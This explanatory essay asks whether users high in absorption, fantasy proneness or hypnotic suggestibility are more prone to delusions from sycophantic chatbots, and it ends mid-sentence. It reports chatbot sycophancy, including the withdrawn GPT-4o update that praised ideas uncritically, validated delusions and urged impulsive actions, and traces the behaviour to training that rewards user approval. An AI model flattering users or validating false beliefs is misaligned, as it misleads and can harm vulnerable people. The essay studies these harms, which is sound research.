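# Do highly absorptive users face greater risk from sycophantic chatbots?

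## Sycophantic chatbots, delusions and the question of who is susceptible

More than a billion people use AI chatbots. A small minority have reportedly developed delusions during long conversations with one, such as believing that they had made a world-changing discovery or woken a conscious being inside the machine. Many of the psychiatrists who write about these cases suspect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them. But millions of other people talk to the same sycophantic chatbots without coming to such harm. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose a theory of how a chatbot and a user build up a delusion together, but they concede that it does not explain why so few users develop one. The users' traits, circumstances or habits presumably account for part of the difference.

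One trait that may make users more susceptible is absorption, a disposition to become fully immersed in an experience such as a novel, a piece of music or a daydream. Two related traits are fantasy proneness (spending much time in vivid fantasy and sometimes experiencing it as real) and hypnotic suggestibility (responding strongly to suggestions after a hypnotic induction). These traits might matter because a chatbot conversation resembles a story that the reader helps to write and that never has to end. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that publicly reported harms often involve users who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot and ascribe sentience to it. An absorptive person might be more inclined to do both.

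That is still a guess, because no study appears to have measured any of the three traits in chatbot users and then looked at who came to harm. Most of the evidence is indirect. Clinicians sometimes list "immersion" among the risk factors for these delusions, but they mean how a person used a chatbot, whereas absorption is how a person tends to experience almost anything. Someone can therefore spend all night using a chatbot without being highly absorptive.

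### How a chatbot comes to flatter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes a reply by predicting a likely continuation of the conversation. Its replies can therefore sound empathic or authoritative without real comprehension or verified facts behind them, as Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*.

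Much of chatbots' agreeableness seems to come from a later stage of training. OpenAI describes how it trains ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then have it write several responses to a prompt, score these with a set of "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether a response is correct or safe. Others reflect whether users like it, and people often like to hear that they are right, so the process can produce a sycophantic model even if nobody at the company intends it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) traces sycophancy to training that rewards user satisfaction, because such training also rewards validation, including validation of irrational views.

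Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, so agreeing with a correct statement doesn't count. Augustin and colleagues argue that writers on delusions apply the term to too many behaviours, among them validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotions. They would limit it to validation and the failure to challenge, and treat elaboration as a separate mechanism. This distinction could matter a good deal for absorption, because a person might be indifferent to praise and still get carried away by a chatbot that keeps elaborating on their idea.

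The best-documented lapse into sycophancy began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the new version praised almost any idea uncritically and supported even outright delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described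 the withdrawn model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial relied on aggregate measures such as ratings and usage patterns, which would barely change if the update seriously harmed a few susceptible users while most were content.

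### Delusions and merely mistaken beliefs

The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Its longer definition, which Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) reproduce in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, describes a delusion as a false belief about external reality that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. This definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts.

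A mistaken belief gives way more easily than a delusion. Someone who thinks she has proved a theorem, but drops the idea when a colleague finds the error, was only mistaken. Bortolotti and Miyazono contrast this with the case of a woman who believed that a man was in love with her and meant to propose. On the phone, he denied any such feelings and hardly remembered her, yet she went on believing it. The cultural clause in the definition of delusion excludes many beliefs that look odd to outsiders, such as those of a small religious group.

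The border between delusions and other beliefs is not sharp. Bortolotti and Miyazono note that conviction in a delusion can fluctuate, and that ordinary people also cling to beliefs against the evidence, for instance about their own talents. Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a belief that dominates someone's life without being a delusion. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025) write in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* that an overvalued idea usually grows gradually, fits the person's existing values and is shared by others, whereas a delusion tends to arrive suddenly and be held by one person alone. They add that the internet has already made it harder to distinguish the two by whether anyone else shares the belief, because people can now find a community for almost any belief.

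Chatbots make it even harder to distinguish overvalued ideas from delusions. In the typical press account, the conviction builds over days or weeks, like an overvalued idea, but no other person shares it and the only agreement comes from the chatbot. Tong and colleagues accept that existing reports cannot reliably separate overvalued ideas from primary psychotic illness, or from mood disorders in which the delusions happen to concern AI.

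"AI-associated delusions" is the most careful name for delusions that arise or grow during sustained chatbot use, because it does not assume that the chatbot caused them. Augustin and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for false beliefs that the user and the chatbot actively construct together. The wider sense suits the evidence better because, as they acknowledge, most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment and none has established causation.

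### From a hypothesis to a disputed label

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had been experimenting with chatbots and had a gut feeling that they could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Augustin and colleagues summarise his reasons as being that the exchanges seem so realistic and that the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. His hypothesis was about susceptible people from the start, not users in general, and sycophancy became central to it later. Østergaard has since said that he is quite certain of a causal link, but that his "personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. He wants clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments.

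Public attention came in June 2025, when the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's report on people whose conversations with ChatGPT had turned to conspiracies and AI sentience. The Star republished it as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). The report opened with Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before asking it about the idea that reality is a simulation. He had no relevant history of mental illness, according to the extract in Longreads (2025). He began that conversation in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the over-agreeable update, so the update alone cannot explain what happened to him. The Wall Street Journal followed in July and August, by which time professionals were starting to speak of "AI psychosis", according to the Online Journalism Awards' entry for *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*.

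Specialists object to both parts of that label. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations and disorganised thought as well as delusions, but the cases that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin's team analysed seemed to show only delusions, Scientific American reported in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. James MacCabe of King's College London told Wired that "AI delusional disorder would be a better term", a remark quoted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, O'Toole's (2025) post to a mailing list on word origins. Tong and colleagues disagree because they think the bizarre content and the damage to daily life look more like schizophrenia. They prefer "AI-induced psychosis" as more precise, but the term loses most of that precision because they also say that "induced" carries no causal claim.

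The other half of the label attributes the condition to AI. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, reply that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Torous grants the precedent but sees a difference: a clinician can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, whereas a chatbot really does talk back. Even so, he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, and it never reached his clinic. He thinks that people now apply the label whenever a chatbot is involved at all. With two co-authors he has proposed sorting cases by the chatbot's role:

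- As a *catalyst*, it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
- As an *amplifier*, it worsens an existing condition.
- As a *co-author*, it develops a storyline with the user that encourages risky acts.
- As an *object*, it is what the delusion is about.

Torous considers catalyst cases very rare, but they are the cases where absorption would matter most as an explanation. Augustin and colleagues argue that when a previously healthy person develops a delusion, models of schizophrenia are of limited use and other vulnerabilities must be the main explanation. Absorption would be one such vulnerability, since it is an ordinary personality trait and not a symptom. Research on this has barely started. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented cases.

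### Three claims inside one question

"Do highly absorptive users face greater risk from sycophantic chatbots?" can mean at least three things.

1. **The baseline claim:** absorptive people develop more delusions whatever they use.
2. **The usage claim:** absorptive people use chatbots more, or use them differently.
3. **The moderation claim:** the same sycophancy does more harm to absorptive people than to others.

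In statistics, moderation means that one variable changes the size of another variable's effect. A hypothetical experiment shows why only the last claim describes moderation. Suppose researchers recruit 20,000 people who are low in absorption and 20,000 who are high in it. They give half of each group a sycophantic chatbot and the other half a blunter one, keep everyone's hours of use equal, and count new delusions after a year. The table gives fictitious results per 10,000 people.

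| | Blunter chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Low absorption** | 10 | 20 |
| **High absorption** | 30 | 40 |

Absorptive people have 20 more cases than the rest in both columns, so the baseline claim holds. But sycophancy adds 10 cases in each row, so absorption does not moderate its effect: (40 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 0. If the bottom right figure were 70 instead of 40, sycophancy would add 40 cases among absorptive people and 10 among the rest. The difference between the two effects would then be 30, which would mean that absorption moderates the effect of sycophancy.

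This table cannot test the usage claim, because the researchers fixed everyone's chatbot and hours, which people choose for themselves outside the laboratory. Suppose that absorption made no difference to anyone's response, so that both rows showed 20 cases per 10,000 with the sycophantic chatbot and 10 with the other, but that 60% of absorptive people and only 20% of the others chose the sycophantic one. The absorptive group would then have 16 cases per 10,000 and the other group 12. A survey would find a link between absorption and delusions even though the sycophantic chatbot was equally harmful to both kinds of user.

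Whether absorption appears to moderate the effect of sycophancy can depend on the scale used. If the bottom right figure were 60, sycophancy would double the number of cases in both rows, adding 30 among absorptive people and 10 among the rest. Comparing ratios would then show no moderation, but comparing the number of added cases would. For prevention, the count is usually the better guide, since it shows how many delusions a blunter chatbot would avert in each group.

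All three claims could be true together, and existing theories emphasize different ones. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people into intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. The first step is the usage claim, applied to illness instead of absorption. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, come closest to the moderation claim. They call for tests of "dose-by-vulnerability interactions", meaning whether hours of use, night-time use or emotional intensity do more damage to people who are already vulnerable. Their examples of vulnerability are past trauma, disturbed sleep and schizotypy, a cluster of personality traits that resemble mild psychotic symptoms. They don't list absorption, but the same tests could include it.

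### Three outcomes

"Risk", like "greater", can mean several things. One possible outcome is mind attribution, the judgement that a chatbot can think, feel or be conscious. Another is a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which the user's conviction in a false and often grandiose belief keeps rising. A third is over-reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for judgement or emotional support more than its reliability or the user's interests warrant. Augustin and colleagues also distinguish AI-associated delusions from excessive trust in a human-seeming machine and from emotional harm more generally.

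These outcomes may well reinforce one another, and Torous counts ascribing sentience to a chatbot among the risk factors for harm, but each can also occur without the others. A reader who is easily absorbed in fiction might feel a vivid presence in the chatbot and enjoy it as she enjoys a character in a novel, without forming a false belief about the world. A man who regards the same chatbot as a calculator might trust its praise of his physics theory all the more, because he assumes that a calculator has no reason to flatter him. Someone else might consult it over every small decision without believing anything strange about it or about themselves. Absorption could plausibly predict the first of these cases but not the other two.

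## What absorption, fantasy proneness and hypnotic suggestibility are, and how they are measured

### Absorption

The concept of absorption came out of research on hypnosis. Some people respond to hypnotic suggestions far more than others, and psychologists wanted to know how else they differed. In *Openness to Absorbing and Self-Altering Experiences (“Absorption”)* (1974), Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson proposed that one difference was absorption, a disposition to have episodes of "total" attention in which a single object takes up all of a person's capacity to perceive, imagine and think.

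The usual measure is the Tellegen Absorption Scale, a list of 34 statements about oneself. In the original version the respondent marks each statement true or false, and the score is the number marked true. *The Sensory and Perceptual Scaffolding of Absorption, Inner Speech, and Self* sorts the statements into five subscales, which cover quite different experiences:

- **Imaginative involvement:** drifting so far into thought during a routine task that one forgets doing it.
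- **Aesthetic involvement in nature:** enjoying the changing shapes of clouds.
- **Synaesthesia:** finding that different smells have different colours.
- **Altered states of consciousness:** "stepping outside" one's usual self.
- **Extrasensory perception:** sensing another person's presence before seeing them.

Researchers divide the scale into different subscales, so subscale results from different studies often can't be compared. *Cognitive Gain or Handicap* (Kállai, Vincze and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses six subscales.

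One statement used to measure absorption, quoted in *Parental loss of family members within two years of offspring birth* (Gribneau Bahm, Duschinsky and Hesse, 2016), is "At times I feel the presence of someone who is not physically there." If a study found that absorptive users were more likely to sense a mind in a chatbot, part of that result might only show that people who sense presences in general also sense them in chatbots. Researchers could check by leaving such statements out and seeing whether the link remains.

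Scores on the true/false version run from 0 to 34. Glicksohn and Ben-Soussan (2020), in *Immersion, Absorption, and Spiritual Experience*, give a normal median of 19 and report that 5.6% of their comparison sample scored 29 or more. They also cite a study in which meditators averaged 23 and non-meditators 18. The scale has no standard cut-off for "high", and researchers often compare the highest scorers in their own sample with the rest.

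Many newer studies replace the true-or-false answers with ratings from 0 to 4, which raises the maximum score to 136. *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* gives a German average of about 60 on that version, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 20. A score of 60 is therefore ordinary on the rated version but impossible on the true-or-false one. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* used a 12-item short form in 2026.

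Whatever the scale measures is fairly stable. Green, Lynn and colleagues (2020), in *Hypnotic Responsiveness and Dissociation*, cite a correlation of .91 between scores taken a month apart. A correlation (*r*) ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 means they rise together along a perfect straight line.

### Fantasy proneness

Sheryl Wilson and Theodore Barber came across fantasy proneness in the early 1980s, when they interviewed 27 women who were excellent hypnotic subjects. All but one described a rich fantasy life that began in childhood and could feel as real as reality. Such accounts were much rarer among 25 women who responded less well to hypnosis. Because Wilson and Barber started with excellent hypnotic subjects, their interviews could not show how many fantasy-prone people respond well to hypnosis.

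The interviews led to a 52-item questionnaire, the Inventory of Childhood Memories and Imaginings, which covers childhood and adult life. Green and colleagues' examples include vividly re-experiencing the feel of a breeze, pretending to be someone else, leaving one's body, and seeing or hearing a ghost. The score is the number of items that apply.

The Creative Experiences Questionnaire is a shorter alternative with 25 yes/no items. One item asks whether the respondent believed as a child that dolls and stuffed animals were alive. Researchers studying chatbots would want to ask adults a similar question. Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, report that people's scores barely change over six weeks (*r* = .95) and that the questionnaire agrees well with the older inventory.

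Fantasy proneness places more emphasis than absorption on inventing what one gets lost in. An absorptive person may need a film or a piece of music, whereas a fantasy-prone person can imagine without one and may do so for hours a day. The definition of fantasy proneness also includes sometimes experiencing the fantasy as real, which is closer to false belief.

Daniel and Mason discuss the suspicion among some researchers that fantasy-prone people say yes more readily to questionnaire items about strange experiences, whether or not they have had them. If so, fantasy proneness would correlate with scores on almost any other questionnaire about strange experiences, including one about experiences with chatbots.

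### Hypnotic suggestibility

Absorption and fantasy proneness scores rest on how people describe themselves. To measure hypnotic suggestibility, researchers give people suggestions and see how they respond. A common test is the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, Form A, which takes about an hour and works with a roomful of people. Green and colleagues played it from a recording to groups of 9 to 39 students. It goes as follows:

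1. Participants close their eyes and think of their head falling forward.
2. An induction of about 15 minutes encourages their eyes to close and stay closed.
3. The recording suggests simple movements. In one, participants imagine a force pulling their outstretched hands together, while the voice repeats that the hands are moving "closer and closer".
4. It then suggests that they cannot do something, such as bend a stiff arm, and invites them to try.
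5. The hardest suggestions concern perception and memory. Participants hear a fly that isn't there, forget what has happened, or touch their ankle after the session without knowing why.
6. Afterwards they record in a booklet what an onlooker would have seen, for instance whether their head fell at least two inches.

Each of the 12 suggestions is worth one point. *Attention or instruction* (Martin, Sackur and Dienes, 2017) treats scores of 0 to 4 as low, 5 to 8 as medium and 9 to 12 as high.

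A student who lowers her hand to be polite gets the same point as one whose hand seems to sink by itself, so Green and colleagues also asked participants to rate how automatic each response felt. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) conclude from earlier research that mere compliance does not explain hypnotic responding.

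The Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, has the same basic structure, but an examiner scores the person's responses to suggestions that get harder as the test goes on. *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall* describes it as the gold standard and counts 8 or more as high. Martin and colleagues class an 8 on the Harvard scale as medium, so "highly hypnotisable" can mean slightly different things in different studies. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensitivity and Hypnotizability in Motor Imagery* estimates that about 15% of people are highly hypnotisable, 15% are low and 70% fall in between.

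Hypnotic suggestibility scores may be relevant to chatbot users, even though they aren't hypnotised, because a hypnotic induction seems to add little. Lush, Botan and colleagues put its contribution at around 10% and attribute even that to the word "hypnosis". According to *The High-Risk Model of Threat Perception* (2025), response to hypnotic suggestion correlates at .67 to .87 with suggestibility more generally. Many researchers now regard hypnosis as one setting for phenomenological control, a broader capacity to change one's own experience to fit a suggestion or expectation.

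Lush, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *The phenomenological control scale*, adapted a hypnosis test to measure this capacity directly. They removed every reference to hypnosis, sleep or a special state, and presented the test as a measure of the ability to create experiences. People scored higher on it than on the hypnosis version. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, explain that low scorers moved towards the middle, possibly because the new framing discouraged fewer people.

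The scale has 10 suggestions, and participants rate how strongly they experienced each from 0 to 5. The 299 people in the German study averaged 1.8, almost the same as the original sample. They responded most to the suggestion that a heavy object was pulling their hand down (3.6). Suggestions of a taste averaged 1.9, and the suggestion of a mosquito averaged 1.5. Hardly anyone responded to the suggestion that they would not see one of three coloured balls on the screen (0.3). The test ran online and typically took 16 minutes, so it could fit into a survey of chatbot users. In Imaizumi and Suzuki's (2025) *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, scores from two sessions a month apart correlated at .78.

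### How closely the traits go together

Green and colleagues used the Tellegen scale, the 52-item fantasy inventory and the Harvard scale to measure all three traits in 156 American undergraduates who had never been hypnotised. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives their shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for.

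| Pair of traits | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Absorption and fantasy proneness** | .63 | 40% |
| **Absorption and hypnotic suggestibility** | .30 | 9% |
| **Fantasy proneness and hypnotic suggestibility** | .27 | 7% |

Absorption and fantasy proneness overlap so much that Green and colleagues group both under immersion in imaginative experience. Earlier studies they cite found even higher correlations between the two questionnaires, from .67 to .81. A study of chatbot users would probably struggle to separate the effects of the two traits.

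Hypnotic suggestibility is much more distinct. Its correlation with absorption is .30, so absorption accounts for only 9% of the differences in suggestibility (.30 × .30 = .09). If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, about 60% of people in the top half for absorption will also be in the top half for suggestibility, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated. Evidence that suggestible people are at risk from chatbots would therefore be only weak evidence about absorptive people, and vice versa.

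The link may be weak for several reasons. People describe their lives in one test and respond on the spot in the other, and measures that use such different methods tend to agree less. Getting lost in a novel one has chosen is also not much like feeling one's arm stiffen at the suggestion of a recorded voice. A person's response to hypnosis also depends on motivation, rapport with the hypnotist and expectations about what will happen.

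Expectation predicted hypnotic suggestibility better than either trait did. Just before the session, Green and colleagues asked students whether they would enjoy hypnosis, whether they would be good at it and how many suggestions they would respond to. The answers correlated at .39 with the Harvard score and accounted for 15% of the differences in it. Absorption accounted for another 5%.

Some evidence suggests a stronger link. *The High-Risk Model of Threat Perception* describes absorption and hypnotisability as highly correlated, particularly among people who score high on both. In *Cognitive Modulation of Psychophysical, Respiratory and Autonomic Responses to Cold Pressor Test*, 21 highly hypnotisable people averaged 23.6 on the absorption scale, while 19 people low in hypnotisability averaged 13.8. But the study left out the majority of people, who fall between these extremes, and this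 makes the relationship look stronger than it is across everyone. Scores in the low group also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter would exceed the normal median of 19.

### Why the setting changes the correlation

Even a correlation of .30 may be too high. In 1986 James Council, Irving Kirsch and L. P. Hafner found that absorption correlated with hypnotic suggestibility only when people filled in the absorption questionnaire in a hypnotic setting. Their explanation, as summarised by Parris and Dienes (2013), is that filling in the questionnaire may help to create the correlation by changing how people expect to respond to hypnosis. Someone who has just agreed that she gets carried away by music and films may conclude that she will be good at hypnosis, and then respond more because she expects to. Someone who has answered "false"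 to many of the questions may expect to respond less.

Oakman, Woody and Bowers (1996), in *Contextual influences on the relationship between absorption and hypnotic ability*, found the same effect of context in 88 students. The effect did not appear for a questionnaire about dissociation (disruptions in the normal unity of memory, identity and awareness), and they thought the pattern was hard to explain by expectation.

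Barnier and McConkey (1999), in *Absorption, hypnotizability and context*, measured absorption in two settings unrelated to hypnosis. Absorption correlated with hypnotisability at .24 when students filled in the absorption scale alongside other questionnaires about imagery and imagination, and at .09 (less than 1% of shared variance) when they filled in only that scale at the start of an ordinary class. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. Barnier and McConkey suggest that a setting that encourages imagination brings out the trait more fully, in which case the higher correlation isn't merely an artefact.

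People can change their absorption scores when they have a reason to. Roche, Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Absorption, Hypnotic Experience, and Instructional Set*, told participants to answer the absorption scale as either a highly hypnotisable person or someone hard to hypnotise would. Their scores rose or fell accordingly. Many people evidently already believe that absorption and hypnotisability go together.

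Green and colleagues recruited students for a study of "personality and hypnosis" and sent the questionnaires home with them about a week before the session. Because the students knew the study involved hypnosis, the correlation between absorption and hypnotic suggestibility could well be lower than .30 when the two are measured in unrelated settings. The setting may matter less for fantasy proneness, since Imaizumi and Suzuki cite evidence that its link with hypnotic suggestibility remains when studies control for setting.

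Chatbot research could easily run into the same problem. If researchers ask people whether they sense unseen presences and then whether their chatbot seems conscious, the first answer may influence the second. Measuring the trait weeks earlier, in what looks like an unrelated study, would be safer.

### Neighbouring traits

Openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, is broader than absorption. *Could electrohypersensitivity be a specific form of high sensory processing sensitivity?* links absorption to the parts of openness that concern fantasy, aesthetics and feelings. But openness also includes an interest in ideas and unfamiliar values. Someone who loves arguing about political theory and never cries at films could be very open without being absorptive.

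Dissociation is harder to separate from absorption because researchers disagree about the boundary between them. Gribneau Bahm and colleagues treat absorption as a normal form of dissociation, and the most widely used dissociation questionnaire includes an absorption subscale. Its other subscales cover gaps in memory and feelings of unreality, which absorptive people don't necessarily have. In the study by Green and colleagues, the eight items that best identify serious dissociative disorders had almost no correlation with hypnotic suggestibility (.09).

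Kállai and colleagues studied 1,078 Hungarian patients and healthy volunteers and found that absorption correlated at .40 with schizotypy, a cluster of traits that resemble mild psychotic symptoms. Absorption correlated at .54 with magical ideation, a tendency to believe in things like telepathy or hidden influences. Statements about sensing presences may account for some of this overlap, but schizotypy also includes unease with other people and disorganised thought or speech, which are not part of absorption. Phenomenological control overlapped less with schizotypy. Imaizumi and Suzuki tested 261 people and found that it correlated at .22 with unusual perceptions and beliefs, and hardly at all with social unease.

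The hypnosis scales test whether a suggestion changes what someone feels or does, whereas gullibility is a readiness to accept claims on poor evidence. A participant who cannot bend an arm after a suggestion that it is stiff usually knows that nothing is wrong with it. The distinction matters for delusions because they are beliefs. Someone who responds strongly to suggestion might have stranger experiences to explain without being any worse at explaining them.

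Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to give way to leading questions and pressure, for example in a police interview. Daniel and Mason describe the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, in which an examiner reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The first score, "yield", counts how often the person goes along with a misleading question. The examiner then tells the person that there were mistakes and repeats the questions, and the second score, "shift", reflects how far the answers change. This trait may be less relevant to sycophantic chatbots, because the user is often the one asking leading questions and the chatbot goes along with them.

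Maladaptive daydreaming is daydreaming so extensive that it causes distress or interferes with work and relationships. A fantasy-prone person who daydreams for hours without these problems does not have it.

### The trait and the passing state

"Absorption" can also mean the temporary state of being engrossed. *Direct comparisons between hypnosis and meditation* uses it in this sense when it lists absorption, dissociation and suggestibility as the three main components of the hypnotic state. Almost anyone can become absorbed in a good enough film, but people high in the trait become absorbed more often, more deeply or with less help.

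Glicksohn and Ben-Soussan describe how absorption and setting can combine. They placed 32 experienced meditators, one at a time, in a silent, egg-shaped chamber filled with coloured light. A woman who scored the maximum of 34 on the absorption scale reported travelling in a spaceship and meeting God. Another, who scored 32, felt as though she were in her mother's womb. Two cases prove nothing about absorptive people in general. The chamber was also designed to produce unusual experiences, and no one could have predicted from the women's scores alone what they would experience on an ordinary day.

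The immersion that clinicians list as a risk factor for AI-associated delusions is closer to absorption as a state than as a trait. If researchers measured absorption only after someone had fallen ill, they would have to ask whether the person's answers described a lifelong disposition or their experience over the previous month.

### One invented user

Someone who scores 31 out of 34 on the absorption scale and 2 out of 12 on the Harvard scale is unusual but not extremely rare. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at .30, about 4% of people in the top 5.6% for absorption will be in the lowest 15% for suggestibility, or about 11% if the correlation is .09.

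Helen, who scores high on absorption, starts writing a ghost story with a chatbot one evening. We would expect her to picture the house clearly, lose track of time and perhaps feel that the ghost is in the room. We couldn't predict from her score whether she will believe in the ghost the next morning or open the chatbot again that week.

Suppose the chatbot writes that it has woken up and that she can feel its presence as a warmth in her hands. Her Harvard score suggests that she will probably feel nothing. An experiment by Martin and colleagues supports this. They showed people a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. They told some that people with their level of hypnotisability were good at making it flip, and others that such people were good at holding it steady. Highly hypnotisable people reported about 12 more flips a minute after the first message than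 after the second, compared with about 4 more among everyone else. The highly hypnotisable people may have changed only what they reported, not what they saw, but the message affected them more either way.

Helen's score of 2 on the Harvard scale is less reassuring than it looks. She may have scored low because she dislikes the idea of hypnosis, in which case she might score nearer the middle on the Phenomenological Control Scale. And if the chatbot instead tells her that her theory of harmony will transform music, believing it means accepting a judgement rather than feeling a sensation. The Harvard scale doesn't test how people respond to praise or weigh evidence, so her low score is no reason to think she would doubt the claim.

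## What the three traits predict where no chatbot is involved

People reported contact with unseen minds long before chatbots existed, and absorption helps predict who reports it. The most extensive evidence comes from four studies of more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, which the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, the psychologist Kara Weisman and their colleagues published as *Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths* (2021). The researchers wanted to know why some people hear God speak or feel a dead relative in the room, while others of the same faith never do.

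### Who senses gods and spirits

For the first study, fieldworkers interviewed about 300 committed believers at length in churches, shrines and temples. Some were evangelical Christians and the rest followed another locally important religion, according to Reynolds's *These two factors are linked to the experience of otherworldly phenomena* (2021). The interviewers asked people whether they had heard a voice with their ears or in their mind, and whether they had turned to see who was speaking. Some then explained that they had only meant a general closeness to God. The second study used shorter interviews with about 1,000 people, and the last two used questionnaires. Three of the four studies, with 1,362 participants in total, included the absorption scale.

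The researchers also measured what they call porosity, the idea that thoughts and feelings can pass between mind and world without speech, action or the senses. One measure used short stories. In one story, Mary has been angry with her neighbour Jane for a long time, Jane falls ill, and the participant says whether Mary's anger could be the cause. The other measure was a list of statements, for instance that spirits can read unspoken thoughts.

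Both porosity and absorption predicted who reported sensing gods and spirits. People in more secular places, such as urban China, reported fewer of these experiences, according to *Stanford researchers identify two factors in experience of otherworldly phenomena* (Stanford University, 2021).

The clearest effect sizes come from *Shifting Between Models of Mind* (2025), in which Weisman and Luhrmann registered their predictions in advance and then repeated the fourth study with 1,779 American adults. Participants said how often they had spiritual experiences, such as hearing a spirit speak outside their head. They also answered questions about hallucination-like experiences (hearing a voice and finding nobody there) and about the paranormal. In the table, 0.35 means that people one standard deviation higher in absorption scored, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher on spiritual experience.

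| Predictor | Spiritual, alone | Spiritual, adjusted for the other trait | Hallucination-like and paranormal, alone | Hallucination-like and paranormal, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Absorption** | 0.35 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.32 |
| **Porosity (statements)** | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.34–0.35 |
| **Porosity (stories)** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34–0.35 |

Absorption has an association of 0.35 with spiritual experience, so on its own it accounts for roughly 12% of the differences in that experience. That is respectable for a personality questionnaire, but the association falls by about half, to between 0.13 and 0.20, once the analysis takes porosity into account. Absorptive people apparently report more contact with spirits partly because they also tend more to think of minds as porous. Some of the porosity statements mention spirits, which probably helps them predict spiritual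 experience. However, the stories about angry neighbours still predict spiritual experience better than absorption does, even though they don't mention spirits.

Belief in porosity also depends more than absorption does on upbringing and the people around someone. Religious affiliation accounted for 21–22% of the differences in agreement with the porosity statements, but only 4–5% of those in absorption. Even so, 59% of the non-religious participants accepted at least one way in which a mind might be porous. A study of chatbot users that measured absorption but not porosity could easily attribute to absorption an effect of believing that minds are porous.

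These correlations are between answers people gave in a single survey, which typically took 27 minutes. As with absorption and hypnosis, answering one questionnaire may have influenced answers to the next. A general habit of saying yes is a less likely explanation. Two unrelated questionnaires in the survey, about enjoying hard thinking and feeling in control of one's life, predicted unusual experiences less well, even when Weisman and Luhrmann counted only the items on which a "yes" raises the score. But this doesn't rule out a habit of saying yes only to *strange* questions.

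High scorers are also a minority of those who have the most striking experiences. Glicksohn and Ben-Soussan looked back at 252 people who had completed the absorption scale and found 12 who said they had heard the voice of God. Three of the 12 (25%) scored 29 or more out of 34, compared with 5.6% of their comparison sample.

### Counting the same experience twice

Terhune and Jamieson (2021), in *Hallucinations and the meaning and structure of absorption*, call the 2021 results "somewhat circular" because two of the 34 absorption statements are themselves about sensing a presence. One is about feeling that an absent person is there, and the other is about sensing people before seeing or hearing them.

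Suppose a widow often feels her late husband's presence in the room. She marks the first of these statements as true, which raises her absorption score. She also reports the same experiences as contact with a spirit, which raises her score for spiritual experience. Enough people like her would make the two scores correlate even if none of them had ever become absorbed in a novel.

In their *Reply to Terhune and Jamieson* (2021), Luhrmann's team took the concern seriously and reran their key analyses without the two statements. A rough calculation shows how much difference the statements could make. The direct contribution of the pair to the correlation is

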